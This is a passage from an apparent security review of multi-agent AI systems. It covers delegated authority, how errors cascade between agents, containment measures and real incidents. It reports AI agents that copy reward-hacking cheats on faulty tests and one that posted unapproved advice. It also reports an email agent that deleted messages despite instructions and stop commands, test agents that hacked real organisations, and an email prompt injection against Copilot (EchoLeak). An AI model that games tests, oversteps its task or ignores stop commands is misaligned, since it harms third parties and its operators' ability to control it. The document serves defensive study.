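Both numbers follow from the set-up, in which the bearer token gave access to everything and the subtasks were tiny. In a real company, a token may give less access and a task may need more, so the ratio of 8,100 to 1.5 does not estimate the benefit there. The paper puts more weight on how reach grows. With a broad bearer token, reach grows with every system the company adds, while with the broker it depends on the size of the task.

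The broker does not prevent misuse within a task, such as an order for overpriced valves. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected the broker to any of the frameworks they studied or tested it with a live model. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code. The design also assumes that everyone trusts the broker and the identity system behind it. In the valve purchase, the four companies would first have to agree on who runs both systems.

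### What six national agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* appeared in May 2026. The agency wrote it with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It divides the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from excessive access and from false or stolen identities.
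- Design and configuration risks come from poor set-up, such as checking permissions only when the system starts.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in ways its designers did not expect or an attacker manipulates it.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside components.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can establish what caused an action.

The agencies illustrate the first category with an invented case that resembles the valve purchase. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits all of the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the agent's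 genuine identity.

In another case, an example of the confused deputy problem, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. The agencies also warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old approval long after the reason for it no longer applies.

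The agencies' advice covers permissions that build up across hops and over time. Operators should limit each agent to the resources, operations and period its task requires, use credentials that expire when the job is done, and withdraw extra rights as soon as a subtask ends. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and any delegation they start without approval should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend issuing credentials only when they are needed and requiring a person's approval beforehand. These recommendations are based on expert judgement, and the document includes no measurements of how well they work.

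The agencies say organisations should for now use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and should never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise starting with small, clearly defined jobs and considering whether a simpler solution would do. An agent that reads confidential contracts and can spend €50,000 would be hard to reconcile with that advice. The manufacturer could still let an agent collect and compare quotes, and have its buyer handle the contracts and the order.

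## How a failure spreads from agent to agent

Narrow permissions limit what a faulty agent can do itself, but a cascading failure can still start when other agents use their own permissions to act on its output. Although the freight agent in the valve purchase cannot place an order, the purchasing agent may order from the wrong supplier if the freight agent gives it a wrong delivery date.

### Four routes

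An agent may accept another agent's wrong result as fact. If the supplier's quoting agent confuses single valves with boxes of ten, the freight agent quotes for the weight of 4,000 valves, and the broker's agent adds up the two prices. The purchasing agent then receives an offer whose parts agree because they all rest on the same mistake.

Retries can turn a small fault into an overload. If the supplier's stock database slows down, the agents waiting for an answer may call again, and the extra calls slow it further. A hostile agent can also provoke retries to run up its caller's bill.

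Agents that depend on the same model or service can fail together. If all four companies rent the same language model, an outage stops the whole chain, and an update that makes the model worse at reading units affects every agent at once.

Agents also copy each other's behaviour and pass on instructions they have read. A copied behaviour can do more damage than a single wrong figure because the agent may repeat it on other tasks.

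A failure that spreads by one route can then spread by another. *MANGO Arena* (2026) tested agents in a simulated supply chain, where one model, GPT-6 Luna, exceeded its account's limit of 20 requests a minute. The simulation treated each failed call as an order for zero goods, which exaggerated the swings in orders along the supply chain. The calls stopped failing once the software kept within the limit. The paper recommends recording an agent's decision to order nothing separately from its failure to make a decision.

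### The arithmetic of spread

If a task has 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so almost one task in five fails.

Retries at different layers multiply. Suppose the purchasing agent, the broker's agent, the supplier's agent and the supplier's tool server each make up to three attempts. If the database behind the tool server is down, a single request can produce 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 calls to the database, compared with three if only the tool server retried.

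For errors and copied behaviour, the spread depends on how many agents read each output and how often they accept it. If k agents read each faulty output and each accepts it with probability p, one fault causes kp new ones on average. The fault grows when kp exceeds 1:

- With k = 4 and p = 0.3, kp is 1.2. After ten handovers, one fault has become about six at that stage, since 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2.
- With k = 4 and p = 0.15, kp is 0.6. The spread dies out after affecting 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents on average, including the one where it started.

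Even at kp = 1.2, about 60% of single faults die out because the first few readers happen to reject them. A system can therefore survive many small faults and still be vulnerable to a large cascade.

In a straight chain such as the valve purchase, each output has one main reader, so a fault cannot multiply, but it can still reach the end. If each agent accepts the fault with probability 0.9, it gets through three hops 73% of the time.

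*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general threshold for agents that exchange messages over several rounds. A false claim initially grows when βρ > δ, where β is the chance that the claim passes along one link in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops a claim it has accepted. ρ measures how densely the agents are connected, and equals k if every agent reads k others. The kp rule is the case δ = 1, in which every agent forgets the claim after one round. When the researchers fitted their main model to observed runs, δ was between 0 and 0.025. Agents hardly ever dropped the false claim once they had accepted it, so it could grow even if it passed along each link only occasionally.

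The calculations for steps and readers assume that failures are independent, which is least likely to be true when agents share a model. Suppose three checking agents each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 0.1% of errors get past all three. If they run on the same model and miss the same errors, 10% get past, and the second and third checkers catch nothing more. Shared documents and tools can also cause agents to miss the same errors.

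A shared weakness may raise a task's average success rate. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the task succeeds about 82% of the time when steps fail independently, and 99% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. But when they fail together, each failure affects every step, including any step meant to catch it.

### How readily agents accept an error

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed errors through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent took figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the text for consistency. Each agent saw only the previous one's output. In the paper's example, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the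 wrong figure, the writer blames the rise on supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report as well reasoned.

The experimenters altered 346 figures in the researcher agent's output. GPT-4o, which judged the text without access to the filings, flagged 72% of the altered figures at that stage but only 51% in the final report. By then, many of the bare numbers had become part of a plausible explanation.

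Xie and colleagues tested six agent frameworks by planting an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of them, every agent came to rely on the notice, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. In CrewAI and LangGraph, where a central agent directs the rest, an error that began with the central agent reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph.

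Agents trust their own instructions more than most text, so these results probably overstate how far an ordinary mistake would travel. In a separate test, the researchers inserted a false claim into a message from outside. The claim rarely survived into the final product when it was stated plainly, but when it was presented as company policy, it survived in 85% to 100% of cases in five of the six frameworks. The links between the agents were the same in both cases, so the wording must have made the agents more likely to pass the claim on.

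### What the layout changes

Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest copes. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems, running each system once on GPT-5 and once on DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT writes software in a fixed sequence of roles. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and its judge agent sends faulty answers back for repair. Camel uses a pair of agents to shop online. The researchers took the tasks each system could normally solve and measured how many it still solved with a fault present.

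| Fault | MetaGPT (fixed sequence) | Table-Critic (repair loop) |
|---|---|---|
| Unworkable plan | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Confused roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust other agents' output | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

The repair loop did better throughout, but the systems also performed different tasks, so the layout may not explain the whole gap.

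The last row shows that a more capable model can be less robust. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to make it trust every answer, then put errors into the answers. GPT-5 followed the instructions and let most of the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored the instructions and sent the answers back. When the researchers put invented facts into MetaGPT, GPT-5 did better, solving 45% of the tasks to DeepSeek-V3's 23%.

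Ordinary code handled faults with a recognisable form well. MetaGPT filters out duplicate, looping and misdirected messages before a model reads them, and it still solved over 93% of its tasks despite such faults. The researchers could not test this in the other two systems, which have no comparable message system.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison of layouts because it uses the same tasks, tools and computing budget for each one. The study covers 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark. In one layout, several agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In another, a central agent assigned the work and checked the results.

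The paper reports that errors grew 17.2-fold with separate agents and 4.4-fold with central coordination. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced, not how many more tasks failed. The paper estimates that groups of agents failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. On average, a single agent completed 47% of tasks, separate agents 37% and centrally coordinated agents 46%.

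Central coordination thus avoided most of the loss but did not beat a single agent overall. The type of task mattered more. Compared with a single agent, central coordination raised the score by 81% on financial analysis, where agents could research separate topics in parallel, but halved it on a planning task where each step depended on the previous one.

A layout that limits one kind of fault may spread another. MetaGPT keeps its messages in a shared pool, which helped later agents recover information that an earlier one had lost. But *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, cites a study in which shared pools were the layout most vulnerable to cascading failures. This is probably because every agent reads whatever enters the pool, so false information spreads as widely as correct information.

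### How agents copy cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined whether agents learn to cheat from each other. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work properly. The study ran 17 experiments, each with a plan fixed in advance, and used 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. More than 16,000 of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

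Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct program failed. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the tests and told the agent to stop and explain why if it could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then formed teams whose members could open a shared record of each other's code, which marked code that passed the tests as accepted and code that failed as rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions which said that code passing the tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when they received that sentence, and 4 of 68 team members cheated when they did not receive it.

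Among agents that saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, seeing a single accepted cheat had the largest effect on GPT-4.1, whose cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate rose from 17% to 58%, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which already cheated 44% of the time, reached 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

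Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading to other agents. In one experiment, adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted label as permission and learn the method from the code. Every honest program failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed the agents how to pass it.

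Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation therefore removed most of the effect.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating by one agent would spread. Each agent saw its six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When six agents read each piece of code, the chance of each reader picking up a fault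 only has to exceed about 17% for the fault to spread to more and more agents.

On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. The evidence for growth in the networks therefore comes from a single programming problem, and it is hard to say how general that growth is. The evidence that an accepted cheat encourages copying is much stronger because it comes from many experiments and several models.

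Warnings from honest agents helped most before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% if it was marked as accepted. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without.

All the tasks were programming problems with an impossible test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the study does not show how often this happens in ordinary business use. At the manufacturer, cheating might spread through a shared log of past orders. If the log shows that the ordering system accepted a €60,000 purchase split into two €30,000 orders, other purchasing agents may learn to evade the €50,000 limit the same way.

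### Containing the spread

Each containment measure works on particular routes, and some have hardly any evidence from agents behind them.

| Measure | Route it cuts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on time, spending and attempts | Retries and endless loops | Mostly borrowed from ordinary distributed systems |
| Circuit breakers | Repeated calls to a failing agent | Borrowed; a variant tested on agents as part of a larger defence |
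| Independent checks between hops | Wrong results taken as fact | Tested on agents |
| Isolation | Wrong results, copying and shared overload | Blocking of false claims tested on agents; separate quotas borrowed |
| Different models | Shared failures | Little tested on agents, with mixed results |

**Limits on time, spending and attempts.** *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and found loops or retries without a verified limit in 47 of them. In one, a planning program kept asking the model for a plan until it returned one the software could read. A maximum number of attempts would end such a loop, and a spending limit would cap the bill if the programmer had not set that maximum.

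When agents call each other in a chain, each one should pass on the time remaining from the original limit. If the manufacturer allows 60 seconds for a quote and the broker's agent uses 20, the supplier's agent should get 40 seconds rather than a new 60. Letting only one layer retry failed calls also helps. Both are standard practice in distributed systems.

Retries work best for temporary or mechanical faults. Jia and colleagues found that automatic retries reliably repaired malformed tool calls. But *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites experiments in which blind retries repeated the same errors. For example, asking the quoting agent again will not help if it misunderstands what a box contains.

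A **circuit breaker** is software on the caller's side that counts failed calls to another agent. After five failures in a row, it might block all calls to that agent for a minute. It then lets one call through as a test and resumes normal service if that call succeeds. This would stop most of the 81 calls in the earlier example and give the database time to recover.

An ordinary circuit breaker reacts to error messages and missed deadlines. The quoting agent that confuses valves with boxes answers promptly every time, so the breaker would treat its calls as successful. To stop that agent, the breaker needs a signal based on the content of the answers. *AgentForesight* (2026) describes a model that could provide one by examining each step of a task and deciding whether to continue or raise an alarm. Security vendors already recommend circuit breakers for agents. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*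 suggests placing them between agents that plan and agents that carry out the plans, but it gives no test results, and the company sells a product that includes circuit breakers.

Singh and Pawar also ran their reporting chain with an independent check, a simple program that compared figures with the correct ones. Without checks, 60.7% of the altered figures survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% with a check only at the end and 16.2% with a check after every handover. The check after the first agent caught 75% of the errors by itself.

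Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their comparison exaggerates the effect of timing because the end check could detect errors but not correct them. In another experiment, a similar program still found 67% of the altered figures in the final report, so an end check that could send the report back might do much better than 58.4% suggests. Early checks still have an advantage because they stop later agents from building on the error.

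The program also had the correct figures to compare against, which an operator often lacks. In the valve purchase, the broker could compare the quote with the supplier's published price list and pack sizes. A second agent that reads only the quote would have nothing to check it against.

An error can still spread after it is found unless it is isolated from other agents. Xie and colleagues built software that splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks any claim that contradicts a confirmed one and returns it to the sender for correction. If the contradiction remains after a fixed number of attempts, the software drops the claim and lets the rest of the message through. The paper calls this step a circuit breaker.

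The software kept the planted error out of the final product in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how thoroughly it checked. When the researchers removed only the blocking, the rate fell to 3%, about the same as with no defence. The software is slow, however, taking about 150 seconds per usable result in the fastest mode and 218 in the most thorough, which also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. Two competing defences kept the error out in 76% and 79% of runs but produced a usable, error-free result in only 16% and 11%, so a low infection rate can be the result of a defence stopping the work.

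Vaid's results also suggest that operators should remove rejected work from shared records, because agents copied cheats they could still see. Vaid did not test this and proposes it as a question for future research. Operators can also isolate agents that share a service by giving each one its own quota, as cloud services have long done, so that one agent's retries cannot use up everyone's allowance.

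**Different models.** A checker that runs on a different model from the agent it checks is less likely to fail at the same moment or make the same mistake, though the two models may still share weaknesses. Singh and Pawar asked five models to spot altered figures without access to the original filings. The models caught between 49% and 86% of altered dollar amounts and between 71% and 98% of altered percentages, which were often obviously implausible. A false amount within the normal range for the industry is hard for any model to recognise without the source.

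Mixing models can also lower performance. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on a web research task. Centrally coordinated teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, and teams without a central agent scored 2 points higher. The tests measured how well the teams did the task, not whether their members failed independently, so they don't show whether mixing models makes a system safer.

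An operator can choose different models for its own agents, but the manufacturer cannot do so for the whole purchasing chain. A2A does not show a caller which model another agent uses, so the manufacturer may not know whether all four companies depend on the same one.

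## What recorded incidents show

Most of the misdirection and spreading failures described so far happened in laboratories. Companies have also reported real incidents, which usually began more simply, with a stolen credential, a program left open to the internet, or an agent that went beyond its task.

### The Salesloft Drift tokens

The sales software company Salesloft offered a chatbot called Drift. Customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records, and Drift stored a bearer token for each connection.

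According to *The Trust Cascade* (2026), a review of such cases by the security company CYFIRMA, an attacker got into Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between about March and June 2025. From there the attacker reached the cloud account that held the tokens Salesloft's Drift used to access customers' data. Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker used those tokens to enter the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations. Multi-factor authentication, the extra check people go through when they log in, did not help because the tokens already carried access. Breaking into one company gave the attacker access to everything Drift's customers had allowed it to read.

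The attacker then searched the records for more passwords and keys. The attacker copied a database at Cloudflare, one of the victims, in about three minutes and tried to remove the traces, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token on 20 August, 12 days after the attacker first used them. This ended the attacker's access, but stolen data turned up in extortion attempts long afterwards.

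CYFIRMA argues that each victim's logs showed Drift reading Salesforce as usual, and that only a comparison across customers would have revealed the theft. This may be too pessimistic, since a sudden bulk export could look odd in a single company's logs, although no customer could see that hundreds of others were also affected.

The attacker reached the customers' data by using the tokens Drift's chatbot held, without having to deceive its model. The hosting company Vercel disclosed a similar case in April 2026. One of its employees had connected a work Google account to an outside AI tool, Context.ai, and granted it broad permissions. An attacker who had stolen credentials from a Context.ai employee used that connection to get into Vercel and read settings not marked as sensitive.

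### Wrong advice at Meta

The Meta incident of March 2026 involved no attacker. According to Intelligibberish's *Meta's Rogue AI Agent Granted Engineers Access to Systems They Shouldn't See*, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer had an in-house agent analyse it. The agent posted a wrong answer without waiting for the engineer's approval. The employee followed it, and the resulting changes let engineers see company and user data they had no right to see.

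The exposure lasted about two hours. Meta gave it the second-highest severity rating and said nobody had mishandled user data. Its internal report mentioned other contributing problems without specifying them. Intelligibberish, a blog that relies partly on press coverage, does not report who noticed the exposure or how Meta ended it.

The blog cites an analysis by the news site VentureBeat that calls this a confused deputy problem, because the agent posted with the engineer's credentials. That seems only partly right, as nobody was steering the agent for their own ends. The agent made the error, but it led to a data exposure through the employee's own authority. Narrower permissions for the agent could have blocked the post but not the change that followed.

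The blog also describes an earlier case in which an email agent belonging to Meta's director of alignment deleted more than 200 messages despite instructions to ask first. Stop commands sent by phone had no effect, and the director had to run to the computer to end the program.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports further disclosures that the agent had also accessed four other public services. None of these organisations had asked to take part in a test.

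OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the review began two days later and found three incidents. In one, a Claude model accessed an organisation's production database. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets.

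Anthropic's first explanation was a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Discloses Fourth AI Hacking Incident Involving Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) adds that an invented company name in the exercises matched a real web domain. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, and they tended to dismiss evidence that they were not.

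The fourth incident happened in January and went unnoticed until August. Anthropic then extended its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Each incident involved a single Claude agent that did not try to coordinate with others, so these cases are evidence about agents acting outside their task, not about trust between agents in a chain.

### The test of Anthropic's business systems

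In October 2026, news outlets reported that AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Testers were using the agents in a security test. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), a startup called Cathedral ran the test under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders look for weaknesses.

According to Anthropic, the researchers first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then turned to flaws in the third-party products Anthropic uses for administration, sales, human resources and IT. The data Cathedral's agents reached included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about advanced models, according to Cathedral's draft report.

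Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a "limited set" of systems. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that these systems held business contacts and some basic user account records. Anthropic said that the researchers did not reach users' conversations, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model).

Anthropic's monitoring flagged "some of" the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It is unclear how much the monitoring missed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Anthropic disabled the affected products until their vendors confirmed fixes and had found no sign of anyone else using the flaws.

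The two companies still disagree about the test. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Neither disputes that the access came through suppliers' software. A company can restrict or switch off such software but usually depends on the supplier to fix it.

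### The WorkOS breach

WorkOS, which sells login and access-control software, had an internal tool that combined customer records from its sales, support and messaging systems. On 30 October 2026, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of one of those systems and traced it to the tool. By then someone had copied records in bulk, including contact details, account histories, and excerpts from sales calls and customers' Slack conversations.

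WorkOS first said in *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* that the intruder had used an AI-assisted attack framework, and linked the case to a wider rise in attacks by agents. Four days later, its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* instead attributed the intrusion to an accident during a security researcher's benchmark tests. The researcher had been running an attack framework called ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated environment and reached WorkOS. The researcher contacted the company, supplied evidence that an outside forensics firm matched to the logs, and confirmed deleting the data.

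The agent had first entered the tool on 25 October, five days before anyone noticed. WorkOS lists four weaknesses:

- The tool was reachable from the public internet.
- It accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' own computers.
- It did not limit how fast a caller could request records.
- Monitoring failed to detect the activity in time.

All four are ordinary faults that a human intruder could also have exploited. WorkOS stopped the access by taking the tool off the public internet, fixing its login and replacing the credentials of connected services.

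The press had started to classify the case before the correction came. On 4 November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped WorkOS with two other companies as "AI-linked" breaches. The label fits the three only loosely, since an agent carried out the break-in at WorkOS, while the Northflank breach was connected with AI through what the thieves took.

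### Northflank, Trigger.dev and the theft of AI keys

Northflank hosts software for other developers, whose programs keep passwords and keys in settings called environment variables. The keys often include ones for AI services, which a thief can use to run a model at the owner's expense.

Northflank's *Status* (2026) gives a timeline for 30 October. An alert from the security company Wiz arrived at 11:43 UTC. Northflank's engineers looked at it a minute later and changed the network rules at 12:02. The public warning followed at 13:40. At 13:58, Northflank told customers to assume that the attacker had decrypted all their environment variables and to replace every key. By 15:12, several customers had confirmed that someone had used their AI keys.

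The response was quick, but the timeline starts with the alert, not the break-in. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) noted the next day that the company had not explained how the attackers got in or how many customers were affected. Only customers could replace the keys, so a customer whose agent ran unattended over the weekend might have kept paying for the thief's model use.

Trigger.dev, another platform for developers, disclosed even less. Its chief technology officer says in *Security Disclosure* (Allam, 2026) that an attacker had gained access to the environment variables of some customer organisations, and that the company had blocked the exploit and emailed the account owners. The notice, dated 1 November, does not mention agents or say when the attack took place. Neither company's statement establishes that agents were attacked, used as a way in, or used as tools by the attackers.

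Both thefts seem to belong to a series. KIberblick reports that Wiz counted at least nine affected platforms in October. Railway, one of the platforms attacked that month, published a more detailed timeline in *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), which dates the first exploit to 07:28 UTC on 20 October and its discovery to six and a half hours later, at 13:58. The attack continued until 09:24 the next day, so most of it came after Railway had discovered it. The attacker decrypted stored variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

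*Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Railway believes the attackers were after keys to AI services. It also describes a breach at Zeabur, a smaller platform, where an attacker read about 3.2 million stored variables from 321,810 accounts. Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired. The company had not changed them since January 2024, and it overlooked them when it replaced its credentials after an earlier breach in August. This is an example of permission creep over time, although it involved an administrator's token rather than an agent's.

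A company's customers may not know of the supplier that loses their data. Intruders breached Fireworks AI, a supplier to the note-taking company Notion. In November, Notion warned that the intruders had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its customers' workspaces, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

### Agents as attackers' tools

Criminals and spies also deliberately use agents in attacks. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes attackers who took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider, with agents doing nearly all the work.

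In July 2026, an attacker used two open-source agent frameworks against government systems in Taiwan. CYFIRMA cites the Israeli security firm Dream, which counted 12 waves of activity over four days, with up to eight sub-agents in a wave. Dream says the operation compromised at least 85 accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had assisted a conventional intrusion, but the detailed figures come only from Dream. Dream also cautioned that a person still chose the target and set the objective. The agents delegated work to each other, but the attacker controlled all of them and so didn't need to exploit trust between them.

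The cases differ most in how long they took to come to light:

| Incident | Authority used | Role of agents | Time to detection or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Tokens granted by customers | Route | 12 days from first use of the tokens to revocation |
| Meta | An engineer's, then another employee's | Source of the wrong advice | Exposure lasted about two hours |
| Claude test in January 2026 | None from the third parties | Intruder, by mistake | About seven months |
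| Anthropic's business systems | Access through suppliers' software | Testers' tool | Access cut the same day |
| WorkOS | A developer credential | Intruder, by mistake | Five days |
| Northflank | Customers' stored keys | None established | First patch 19 minutes after the alert; start unknown |
| Trigger.dev | Customers' stored keys | None established | Not disclosed |

Automated alerts started the quickest known responses, at Northflank and, at least in part, at Anthropic. The longest delay was in the January test of Claude, where Anthropic had the transcript all along but for months nobody recognised what it showed.

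### Has anyone exploited trust between agents?

In laboratory tests, a hostile agent got another agent to reveal data or buy shares just by asking questions and making false claims. No confirmed campaign has used this method. CYFIRMA, reviewing cases up to August 2026, notes that Microsoft's red team has named "inter-agent trust escalation" as a type of failure, but that this does not show that such an attack has happened outside testing. The attackers in the autumn incidents described here instead exploited companies' trust in their suppliers or software's acceptance of valid tokens, which is an older problem.

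The closest real example of misdirection by text is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant collect confidential material and send it out without the user clicking on anything. The product was in wide use, but Microsoft found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw before it was fixed. The flaw also involved a single assistant rather than a chain of agents.

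Attackers may have had easier options. A stolen Drift token gave direct access to a customer's records, whereas a hostile quoting agent has to win a job, keep up a conversation and rely on the caller's model to comply. There may also be few targets so far. The search of 36.1 million domains mentioned earlier found only 310 valid agent cards, though it would have missed agents on private networks.

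The other possibility is that such attacks happen and nobody recognises them. CYFIRMA says the true rate of incidents is unknown because it counts only cases that somebody disclosed and investigated. After the Drift thefts, in which the attacker entered the accounts of more than 700 organisations, public trackers identified only 31 with individually disclosed consequences, which CYFIRMA considers an undercount. It also cites a survey in which 88% of organisations reported suspected or confirmed security incidents involving agents. The survey is weak evidence of the true rate, because a company with a commercial interest sponsored it and respondents could decide for themselves what counted as a suspected incident.

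Attacks between agents probably go unreported more often than key thefts. A stolen AI key leads to an unexpected bill, and a bulk download causes a spike in traffic. If the supplier's agent talked the broker's agent into a worse offer, the manufacturer might notice nothing wrong, because the valves and invoice would still arrive and the logs would show valid identities. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore decent evidence against a large campaign with visible damage, but weak evidence against small deceptions like this one.

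## Handing on less authority at each hop

The attacker who stole Drift's tokens could use them for 12 days to reach everything customers had let the chatbot read. A token that covered one small task, worked only for the agent it was issued to and expired within an hour would have been much less useful to the attacker. Several recent designs give agents tokens like this. At every handover they apply a rule called attenuation, under which an agent may pass on less authority than it has, but never more.

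### Planning for a hijacked agent

An agent should be unable to exceed its delegated authority even if an attacker fully controls its model. Dantuluri and Sundi applied this standard to agent frameworks, and it is a useful test here too.

A lower standard would depend on models that resist every attack. Muruaga cites a test of 13 leading models with 272,000 attacks, in which attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

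A reference monitor outside the model therefore has to decide what an agent may do. The monitor compares each proposed action with a record of delegated authority that the model cannot edit, so it does not need to recognise an attack. If the freight agent's authority covers only quoting for a delivery, its attempt to order valves will fail whether the cause is an attacker, a misreading or a bug.

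### Proving whose agent is calling

A service cannot limit a calling agent's authority until it has identified the agent and whoever is responsible for it. A signed agent card lets a caller check who published the card, but the called agent also needs proof of the caller's identity.

Within one company, this can be a workload identity, which identifies a running program rather than a person. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identities, lets a system check where and how a program is running and issue it a short-lived certificate. The system renews the certificate automatically, so developers don't need to store a permanent password in the code. But the supplier can rely on the broker's certificate only if the supplier has agreed to trust its issuer. The certificate also identifies the broker's program, not the manufacturer it is working for. NIST, the US standards agency, argued in August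 2026 that an agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, describe a working design that makes this link. It relies on a central service called the Provider:

1. A user registers with the Provider, which verifies the person's identity through an outside service.
2. The user registers an agent and signs its identifier, network address and keys. The Provider adds its own signature.
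3. The user writes a contact policy, which lists the agents that may make contact and how many one-time keys each may receive.
4. When another agent wants to make contact, it asks the Provider. If the policy allows it, the Provider sends the address and a single one-time key.
5. The two agents use the key to set up a shared secret. The called agent then issues a token that works only for that caller, for a limited time and number of requests.

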